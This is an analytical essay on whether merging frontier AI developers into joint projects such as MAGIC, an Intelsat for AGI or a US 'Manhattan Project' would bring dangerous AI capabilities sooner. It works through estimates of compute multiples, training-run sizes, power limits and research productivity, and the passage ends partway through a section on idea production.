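# Whether pooling frontier AI resources would speed up AI capabilities

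## The objection and the projects it applies to

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would pool the computing power, data, researchers and technical secrets of competing AI developers in one joint project. The proposed projects are named after earlier collaborations. A "CERN for AI" refers to the particle physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states funds and runs together, a "Manhattan Project" for AI refers to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and an "Intelsat for AGI" refers to the international body that ran early communications satellites. Many supporters want to end the race among developers, which gives each company a reason to skimp on safety to keep up. Critics reply that the merged project would be bigger and faster than any company in the race, so dangerous AI would arrive sooner.

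Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. That work requires compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. People count compute in chips or in FLOP, which are basic arithmetic operations by a computer. A training run is the process that turns data into a working model, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. In *CERN for AI*, a plan from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate that the largest training run of 2023 was roughly ten billion times the size of the largest in 2010, and they call this growth the main driver of recent progress. By their figures, GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

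The other driver is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that get more capability from the same compute. As a rough sign of its pace, Juijn and colleagues note that OpenAI priced GPT-4o mini, a later small model, 100 to 200 times lower than the original GPT-4 for seemingly comparable performance. They add that price is an imperfect guide to efficiency. More compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, because a developer with more chips can run more of the experiments that lead to better methods at once.

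A timeline is the expected date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI as systems at least as good as people across cognitive domains. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. The objection concerns the dangerous threshold, the level at which an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, which may be well below AGI. Preparation time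 is the calendar time left before AI reaches that threshold. A developer's lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when the next developer does.

### How merging could bring the threshold closer

Suppose three companies own 100,000 identical chips each, and each uses a fifth of them for its largest training run. The largest run then uses 20,000 chips. If the companies merge and keep the same share, it uses 60,000. It could use more, because a single project doesn't need to run three near-identical sets of experiments, and its researchers no longer have to solve problems that a rival has already solved and kept secret. The merger adds no chips, but it triples the compute behind the most advanced system, and that system determines when AI reaches the dangerous threshold, whatever the average developer is doing. Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI development, has estimated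 how much larger a real pooled run could be.

People who favour merging, or are undecided about it, accept much of this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) starts from the presumption that combining all Western compute would speed up AGI. The 2026 note argues for an international project that would do training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. Its author concedes that this would accelerate AI development, but thinks the added control over the process is worth it.

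Reaching advanced AI sooner is bad if safety work needs the time. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wants a merger, writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that nobody yet knows how to keep AI systems aligned with human values as they become more intelligent, or how to secure them against theft. If that knowledge builds up year by year, there will be a year's less of it if advanced AI arrives a year earlier.

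The argument has two weaknesses. First, a project with more chips need not use them for a bigger model. Second, pooling could also slow progress. According to a 2024 Forethought paper, a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, and it might provoke China into trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The paper leaves open whether these effects would outweigh the gain from pooled compute.

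### Which joint projects the objection reaches

Whether the objection applies to a project depends mostly on whether the project would absorb existing AI development or run alongside it. Brundage lists this among the questions that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves open, so a proposal's label is little help in sorting it. The table lists who would belong to each of the main projects and what each would forbid outsiders to do. An exclusive project is one that would forbid anyone outside it to train frontier AI.

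| Project | Members | Rule for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Any state that signs, ideally with the United States and China among the first | No training run above a compute limit |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founding states, with 52% of votes for the United States; others may buy in | No run above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, on pain of losing AI-related trade |
| American "Manhattan Project" (2024) | The United States, with private companies | None in the recommendation as reported |
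| European CERN for AI | EU states, later perhaps like-minded countries | None |
| Bridge-power partnership (2025) | Mid-sized economies outside the United States and China | None |

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the oldest and strictest plan. It proposes a single secure institution with a monopoly on advanced AI, and a global moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else. Signatory states would require cloud-computing companies to block large training runs, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-4 took. The institution would start with models at roughly GPT-4's level. Its researchers would first try to match existing capabilities in a form they could prove safe, then expand slowly, and stop if the proof failed. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same institution as the world's only AGI project, with a global compute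 cap so that it would not have to race anyone.

The objection fails against MAGIC as written. The project would begin without advancing capabilities, and everyone else would be banned from advancing them, so it could not bring the threshold forward. The remaining doubt is whether the ban would hold, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave political feasibility aside. They also note that part of the safety work might consist of getting the same capability out of smaller opaque models. If those methods leaked, other developers could apply them to the largest models and make them much stronger. Economists use the term spillovers for discoveries that spread through papers, staff moves, leaks or imitation.

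Forethought's Intelsat for AGI is exclusive too, and the objection applies to it in full because the design includes a larger effort. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that the chip supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the AI. Its limit on training outside the project, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times MAGIC's, though the project could revise it. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes deployment and the release of model weights, but not the size or timing of training runs. The United States therefore appears able to set the pace with its own 52% of the votes, within a scaling policy that does need a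 supermajority.

Other single-project plans fall between these two. A plan on the Future of Life Institute's site (2024) would centralise frontier training runs in one facility and let countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they sign up to verifiable safe practices. Ian Hogarth, who became chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "Island model", a joint international laboratory that would study superintelligence at a highly secure site. According to Lawfare, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported something similar. Brundage's plan, unlike the others, relies on growth instead of a ban. A small coalition of companies and countries would first deal with security and safety, then expand until it became the leading player.

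The national version differs because its sponsors want the speed. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, describes it as a public-private partnership. A commissioner could accept the objection that the programme would bring AGI sooner and still support it. How much sooner depends on the programme's form. Funding companies that continue to compete would raise total spending but leave their resources separate, whereas a programme that absorbed the companies would produce the jump in run size described above.

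### Catch-up laboratories and research centres

Two of the projects in the table would start behind the frontier and leave the leading companies as they are. Juijn and colleagues want the European Union to spend 30 to 35 billion euros over three years on a laboratory with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which is a lot by European standards but half the number they report Google alone had ordered. They advise against trying to beat American companies at the current approach to AI, and would fund several neglected lines of research aimed at trustworthy systems. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) later followed up with an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*.

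The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the other plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It is for "bridge powers", states with real AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to keep up alone. The paper puts the United States' share of AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. By its figures for October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the United States had 1,079,000, so pooling all of their chips would give those countries about 7% of the American total.

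A laboratory in that position can bring the threshold closer only through its effect on the developers ahead of it, either by adding to the money that flows into frontier AI or by making the leaders hurry. In the short run, it might even slow those developers by competing for chips and researchers. Chips are scarce, so one that a European laboratory buys is one that an American company does not get, and Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" leading researchers, some of them from the companies at the front. Over several years, though, a big public order gives Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC a reason to expand production, an effect that Forethought counts on for its own project in its 2026 note. The laboratory's new methods can also help the leaders. Juijn and colleagues favour openness where it is responsible, and a technique that a laboratory with 200,000 chips publishes is worth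 more to a company with a million.

Whether a newcomer would make the leaders hurry depends on how close it gets to them. Abecassis and colleagues say that the partnership need not dominate the frontier, but they also want it to "reach and then track or even surpass" it. OpenAI would have little reason to rush if the new laboratory stayed two years behind, but would face the usual competitive pressure if it caught up. Abecassis and colleagues expect the laboratory to attract scarce researchers through responsible development, which other employers would then have to match. That could happen, but the closer the project comes to its goal, the more the case for it depends on this hope.

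It is easier to judge whether the objection applies to a research centre that trains no frontier model. Chatham House describes a proposal for an international coalition for AI research in the spirit of CERN, at a time when no single global institution coordinates work on safer AI. If such a centre kept to safety research, it could affect the date of the threshold only through spillovers.

### Sooner than what?

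Whether a project speeds AI up or slows it down depends on the alternative, and supporters and critics of merging often have different alternatives in mind. Forethought's 2026 note compares its project with regulated private companies, a project run by the US government alone, and a UN-led project.

Most critics seem to picture several companies competing more or less as they do now. In that situation, the fastest company determines when new capabilities arrive, and a merger would multiply the compute available to it, so the objection is at its strongest. The case for merging is also at its strongest, because this is where racing is worst.

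An international project would lose most of its speed advantage if it were compared with an American government project, which would already have pooled the resources of the American companies that hold most of the world's compute. The allies' chips would add only a little to that. The allies would also bring money and their hold on the chip supply chain, but the project would require negotiations among nine governments, and Forethought counts bureaucracy among the reasons an international project might fall behind.

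Merging looks worst when compared with regulated private development. Rules on several companies could reduce the racing between them without building anything larger, so a merger would have less racing to remove and might still speed up development just as much. Forethought's 2024 paper describes this kind of regulation as fairly feasible. It tentatively concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because of a different worry, the concentration of power, but its view that merging would not much reduce the risk of AI escaping human control depends partly on this comparison. Compared with a treaty that stopped frontier training everywhere, any project that trained frontier models would speed up AI capabilities.

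### How close the leading developers stood in late 2026

The effect of a merger depends on how far apart the developers are. If the merging companies are about equally advanced, each has almost no lead it could use to be more cautious, so merging removes a lot of competitive pressure. The merged project's lead is then its distance from the nearest outside developer.

For a Western project, that outsider is probably Chinese. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had reached "near-frontier performance" and that American firms were adopting them widely. It also found that much of this apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the size of the gap depends partly on Chinese developers' access to American models, and a Western project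 could lengthen its lead by guarding its models better, without training anything faster.

The United States and China are less evenly matched in hardware. *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (UA.News, 2026), which relays CNBC's account, reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, judged the gap in computing power still significant, chiefly because of American export controls. Chinese companies had been making up part of the gap by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. A rival with similar models and far fewer chips may be keeping up by imitation, in which case its progress is weak evidence of how fast it would advance alone.

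Brundage describes many American competitors "at fairly similar levels of capability", whose staff carry secrets between them when they change jobs. He wrote before the models of late 2026 existed and gave no measurement, so his remark supports the general claim that many companies are close in capability better than it supports any particular estimate of the gap in months.

### The date, the lead and the time near the threshold

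Arguments about merging often fail to distinguish at least three meanings of "more time": a later date for AI crossing the dangerous threshold, a longer lead for whoever crosses first, and a longer period in which developers work on systems just short of the threshold before going past it. One can increase while another decreases. Suppose the best American company would cross in 5 years, its closest competitor three months later, and a Chinese developer in 5.5 years, and that a merger of the American companies could cross in 4.

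| Case | Threshold crossed | Lead at that point | Time held just short of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 5 years from now | 3 months | None |
| Merged project that presses on | 4 years from now | 18 months | None |
| Merged project that waits | 5.25 years from now | 3 months | 15 months |

In the last case the faster project crosses later than the separate companies would have, because it uses its lead to wait. In the middle case the critics are right, and a year of preparation time is lost. Forethought's 2024 paper gives special weight to the time in the third column, between human-level and superintelligent AI, arguing that safety and governance work is particularly valuable then and that a pause would do the most good. Someone who thinks passing laws or building institutions is the slow part will care more about the date.

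The example also favours the merger by keeping the Chinese developer fixed at 5.5 years. Forethought warns that China might respond by centralising its own development, perhaps more quickly than the West could, which would shrink or erase the lead. It also doubts that a project would easily wait if its founders had won support by presenting it as the way to beat China.

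## How much larger a pooled training run would be

When three equal companies merge, the largest run triples. Real companies are unequal and use their chips for many things besides one run, so the true multiple has to be estimated. The best-known attempt is Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), written for Epoch AI. They imagined the US government consolidating private AI compute and spending as large a share of national income on the project as it spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at their peaks. They concluded that such a project could finish a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times the largest known when they wrote. They neither recommend nor predict such a project, and they assume money and political support in order to study the physical limits.

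### Two routes to the size of the run

The first route starts from money. Apollo took about 0.8% of US GDP at its peak, which would be $244 billion a year today, twice the Manhattan Project's share. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at that rate and work out the run like this:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

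The 0.8 is the fraction of spending that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing speed than it did the year before. The next figure is the computing speed that a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought in 2025, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days. Berg and Ho put the speed that chips reach in training at 40% of their top speed. The final 2 converts from 16-bit arithmetic, which the price figure is based on, to 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast.

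The second route starts from chips. Berg and Ho took Nvidia's data-centre revenue, multiplied it by the American share of world AI compute, depreciated the hardware over four years, and got $99 billion of AI hardware in the United States. They then projected purchases of about $230 billion a year, which would bring the total to the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of them would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They don't show how they calculated this last figure, and it looks high. With the 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic of the first route, the same chips would give about 1.8 × 10²⁹. With either figure, the two routes agree to within a factor of three, which is close for a forecast of this kind.

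The schedule is tighter than the calculations imply. Both routes include three years of chip purchases, so the run can't start until the last chips are working. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to begin in September, and chips often take a quarter or more to go from sale to operation.

### Why there is a two-year answer and a one-year answer

Berg and Ho say that the national project would speed up compute scaling by about two years, with a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2027. They compare this with an earlier Epoch study, which asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and reach that size at the end of the decade.

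How far ahead the project would be depends on how fast the largest training runs would grow without it. The largest model in early 2025, xAI's Grok 3, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from then, it reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the middle of 2029, about a year and a half after the project would. If it grows fivefold a year, it gets there at the end of 2028, and the project's lead is one year. Growth through 2030 is also uncertain because Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would allow a largest run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP that year, a fiftyfold range equal to nearly three years of fourfold growth.

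Their other result, which depends on a footnote, is that consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, even without extra power and with the same fraction of chips going to the largest run. They say this alone would bring scaling forward by about a year.

The second route shows that most of the other year comes from how the project uses its chips, not from Apollo-scale spending. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year is about what private buyers were on course to spend anyway. The project would put all of its chips into a single run for 100 days, or 27% of a year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's final training runs at around $500 million,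 or some 7% of that total. Going from 7% to 27% makes the run nearly four times larger, which is worth almost a year if training runs grow fourfold a year. A company could do that without merging with anyone, if it were willing to stop using its chips for everything else.

The scenario's spending assumption is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. An extra $244 billion would raise that spending by about a quarter, but would add less than a quarter more compute if it mostly bid up prices. Even a quarter more compute is equivalent to less than two months of compute growth.

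### Converting a multiple into years

The conversion behind these figures is simple. Let g be the factor by which the largest run grows each year without a merger, and k the factor by which the merger multiplies it. A run that is k times larger today is the size that the old trend would reach after t years, where gᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives

years gained = ln(k) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. Berg and Ho's comparison uses 4.

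| Multiple of compute (k) | Gain if runs grow 4× a year | Gain if runs grow 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 8 months |
| 4.5 | 13 months | 11 months |

The gain grows with the logarithm of k, so doubling k always adds the same five or six months, whether k goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. An error in k therefore has a limited effect, and estimates of 3 and 6, for example, give gains that differ by about half a year. An error in g moves the date more, because a slower trend takes longer to cover the same multiple.

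### What the multiple was at the end of 2025

Berg and Ho don't show how they got 4 to 5, but anyone can calculate k from estimates that Epoch AI has since published. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers).

| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
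|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they had 6.1 million, which is 3.5 times OpenAI's share. By the formula, merging all five would gain nine to eleven months. If DeepMind were at the top of its interval, it would be the largest developer and k would fall to 2.8, for a gain of eight or nine months. Merging only OpenAI and Anthropic would give a k of 1.7 and a gain of about four months. These are estimates, because the industry is secretive. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

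The five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch's best guess is that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025, many of them on work unrelated to frontier AI, such as choosing which posts to show on Instagram. A government that requisitioned every AI chip in the United States could therefore reach a higher k. If the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute, the figure Abecassis and colleagues give, that would be about 12 million H100 equivalents, or seven times what OpenAI used. The gain would be 14 to 17 months, but much of the country's cloud computing and online advertising would have to shut down.

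A merger of AI companies wouldn't bring in those chips, or even ownership of the ones in the table. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud companies, while DeepMind and Meta's laboratory get an allocation from their parent companies. A merged developer would inherit rental contracts and need the cloud companies' consent to enlarge or rearrange them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That concentration may make pooling easier for a government, which would have five owners to deal with.

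The multiple is probably shrinking. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, partly by renting from rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. In Epoch's illustration, two companies that start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than everyone else hold 80% after five years without merging. If they were the same size and merged then, k would be about 2 and the merger would save at most half a year.

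### A single step forward

Training runs are growing roughly exponentially, and pooling would make them larger without making them grow faster. A merged project with 3.5 times the compute of the leading company would be about ten months ahead of the trend in both its first year and its fifth, because it would still buy chips from the same factories at the same rate. To grow faster than the trend, the project would have to get more chips made.

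Large increases in compute take years. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds roughly a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, an upgrade to a chip factory about two, and a new leading-edge factory four to five. Epoch says a Manhattan-style project could shorten these times, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Still, a project that ordered a new factory on its first day would get no chips from it for several years. Forethought hopes an international project would lead chip makers to expand, but even if it did, the extra chips would arrive well after the initial increase from pooling.

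Chip output also limits how long the present trend can last. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Developers have made up the difference by using a rising share of the chips and training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. If this trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Once developers can no longer increase either their share of the chips or their training times, g falls towards 2.5.

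Slower growth would strengthen the critics' case. If the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, separate companies would take 16 months, instead of ten, to match a pooled run with a k of 3.5. Pooling therefore speeds up AI progress most when that progress is otherwise slowing down.

### What would keep the chips out of one run

Developers need some of their compute to serve customers. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference. If every developer has a similar split, k is unaffected, because the merged project has 3.5 times the research chips as well as 3.5 times the customers. Serving customers is a much bigger problem for the two-year scenario, which needs every chip for 100 days, during which nobody could use ChatGPT. A project that gave up its customers would double its research compute and gain another five or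 six months. It would also lose the income that pays for the chips, which at Anthropic alone was reportedly near $45 billion a year by May 2026. Developers also don't control all of the inference compute. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, it kept control of the chips that ran them.

Most of the research half doesn't go into final runs either. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but final runs took less than a quarter of the compute at all three companies, which operate at very different scales.

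Those proportions mean that the largest known run is far smaller than what even one company could manage. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, all working for 100 days at 40% of top speed, would produce about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 24 times the compute of the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers no longer disclose much, so there may be larger runs unknown to outsiders. But if a single company could do a run about 20 times larger than any so far, a lack of chips within one company can't be the main limit on run size.

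Time is a better candidate. Before a very large run, developers do trial runs at increasing scale to find out what breaks, and each has to finish before the next can start. Berg and Ho list this as a weakness of their estimate and suggest it may partly explain why GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in early 2025, took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Going from Grok 3 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take nearly three tenfold increases in compute. If each took a 100-day run and another 100 days of preparation, the sequence would last about 20 months however many chips the project had. Pooling alone would require a much smaller increase, but a project that combined the 3.5-fold increase from pooling with a normal year's growth would be scaling up 14- to 18-fold at once.

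GPT-5 is a more direct test, because OpenAI had a growing stock of chips and had to choose how to use them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, while its research compute budget rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. OpenAI had learned to get more from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. Scaling up that stage on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more high-quality practice material than OpenAI had time to prepare. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again with the next generation, because the easy gains from the new method would soon run out. A merged company would likewise put its extra chips where they help most, which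 may be in running more experiments rather than a larger training run.

### Power and places

A merger puts chips under one owner but leaves them in the same buildings. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas at 824. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, because its chips are newer.

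If a run has to fit on one site, the largest site limits its size. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Abilene site would reach about a million H100 equivalents in November 2026. A merger that gave OpenAI's researchers the whole of Colossus 2 would then raise the limit only 1.5-fold, which is worth three or four months. To get the full 3.5-fold increase, the project would have to train across several sites at once or build a bigger one, and *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The limit matters only if the project wants to use most of its chips together. A fifth of the five developers' pooled compute is 1.2 million H100 equivalents, which would fit inside Colossus 2 as it stands.

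The two-year scenario needs far more power, and Berg and Ho's estimate looks too low. They put the power for 27 million H100 equivalents at 7.4 gigawatts, above New York City's average consumption of 5.7. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. They add 10% for cooling and other overheads, assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and multiply by the 40% utilisation. That last step assumes that a chip running at 40% of its top arithmetic speed draws 40% of its full power. But chips waiting for data still draw a good deal of power, and a data centre's supply has to cover the peak. Without that step, their estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts.

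Later figures are consistent with this. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips sold worldwide by January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts. Meta plans for its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents on 1.6 gigawatts by 2028. With the newer chips that plan assumes, 27 million would need about 12 gigawatts.

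Berg and Ho argue that power wouldn't hold the project back, because 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas-fired capacity were due in 2027 and the government could claim what it needed under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of others. That would be enough for a run that needs 7.4 gigawatts, but not for one that needs 12. The sites that companies are building are all much smaller than either. The largest that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, and the five largest planned sites together come to about 9. A new gigawatt site started in late 2026 would be finished around the end of 2028, a year after the run was supposed to end. Training across many sites would ease the problem. Berg and Ho considered a single location because it is the hardest case.

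A war would reduce the supply of compute more than power shortages would. Berg and Ho note that a government might start a national project because of a conflict over Taiwan, which would also cut off most new chips. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the chips at the end of that year were less than a year old. A project that lost a year of deliveries would have a third of the compute it had planned on, which cancels a k of 3. It could still pool the chips already in the country, but it would lose the part of Berg and Ho's scenario that depends on new spending.

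### From a larger run to an earlier capability

The estimates so far are of when a training run of a given size would happen. The objection is about when AI would reach a given capability, which also depends on algorithmic progress. A merger would immediately multiply the compute available, but it wouldn't immediately provide the algorithmic progress expected over the next year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply a way to include methods. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in terms of the time it would take a person, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic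 factor A that records how much the methods have improved. If A grows by a factor a each year whatever the merger does, the gain in capability is

years gained = ln(k) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

Whitfill and colleagues estimate a, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, at about 3.5. With k at 3.5 and g at 4, pooling gains just under six months. Berg and Ho's k of 4.5 gives about seven months, roughly half of the year they expect. The gain is smaller because effective compute was already growing about 14-fold a year, so a 3.5-fold jump equals fewer months of growth than it would if only chips were counted. This result holds however steeply capability rises with compute, provided the merged project and the separate companies are on the same curve. But it depends on a, for which the evidence is poor. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 per year, which puts the gain between three and seven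 months.

The merged project has more compute for experiments too, and that should speed up its methods. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, compute is all that algorithmic progress needs:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If the merger multiplies both E and C by k, the methods improve faster for a while, then return to their old rate of improvement, but from a higher level. By then the gain in capability has reached the full ln(k) / ln(g), or almost eleven months for a k of 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is a matter of months.

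An appendix adds human researchers, with a weight of about two thirds in producing new methods. A jump in compute with no extra researchers then gains about nine months. All these longer estimates assume that the merged project's experiments are worth 3.5 times one company's. If discoveries spread quickly between rivals, each company already benefits from the others' experiments, so pooling them adds little and the gain stays near six months.

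The model rests on limited data. To check how the horizon responds to compute alone, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods throughout each family. The horizon rose with compute in much the same way in both, and a single slope explained about 95% of the variation after a correction for how efficiently the developers had trained each model. On that slope, 3.5 times the compute makes the horizon about 1.8 times longer. The curve flattened somewhat at the high end, and they call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. Their model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research, in which case chips could do the work of researchers.

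The model was designed to study a slowdown, and its forecasts show how much the arrival date of a capability can depend on compute. OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, show compute growth slowing from about 2028. On that path, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year and methods slowed along with it, a merger that multiplied compute by 3.5 would bring capabilities forward by about eight months at first and 16 months eventually.

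The largest training run may not determine when AI first reaches a dangerous capability threshold. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Several of the largest models, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did no better than smaller rivals on standard tests. A merged project could train the largest model in the world, and a smaller model with better post-training could still reach the threshold first.

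## What merging researchers, experiments and secrets would add

Besides chips, a merged project would have several developers' researchers, the results of all their experiments, and the techniques each company now keeps secret. Pooling these could bring the dangerous threshold closer even if the project never trained an unusually large model. How much closer depends on how much research the companies duplicate and how much they already learn from each other.

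### How research effort becomes better methods

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the quality of the methods, I is the research effort going into them at that moment, and θ is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues' model uses the same equation, with the same β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and counts only experimental compute as research effort.

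The exponent λ measures how much a project gains from doing more research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and if λ is 0.2, only 1.15 times. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". Two teams may try the same idea, or a new team may have to take the fifth-best idea because other teams are working on the best four. Some work can't run in parallel, because researchers need one result before they can design the next experiment.

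### How well anyone knows λ

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier studies of research in general and got an average λ of about 0.2. They found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured effort by labour. Erdil and colleagues made their own estimates for the US economy and for several kinds of software.

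| Field | Best estimate of λ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.39 | standard error 0.08 |
| US productivity | 1.33 | standard error 0.82 |
| Linear programming | 1.26 | 90% interval 0.22–5.8 |
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 90% interval 0.29–6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 | 90% interval 0.27–6.7 |
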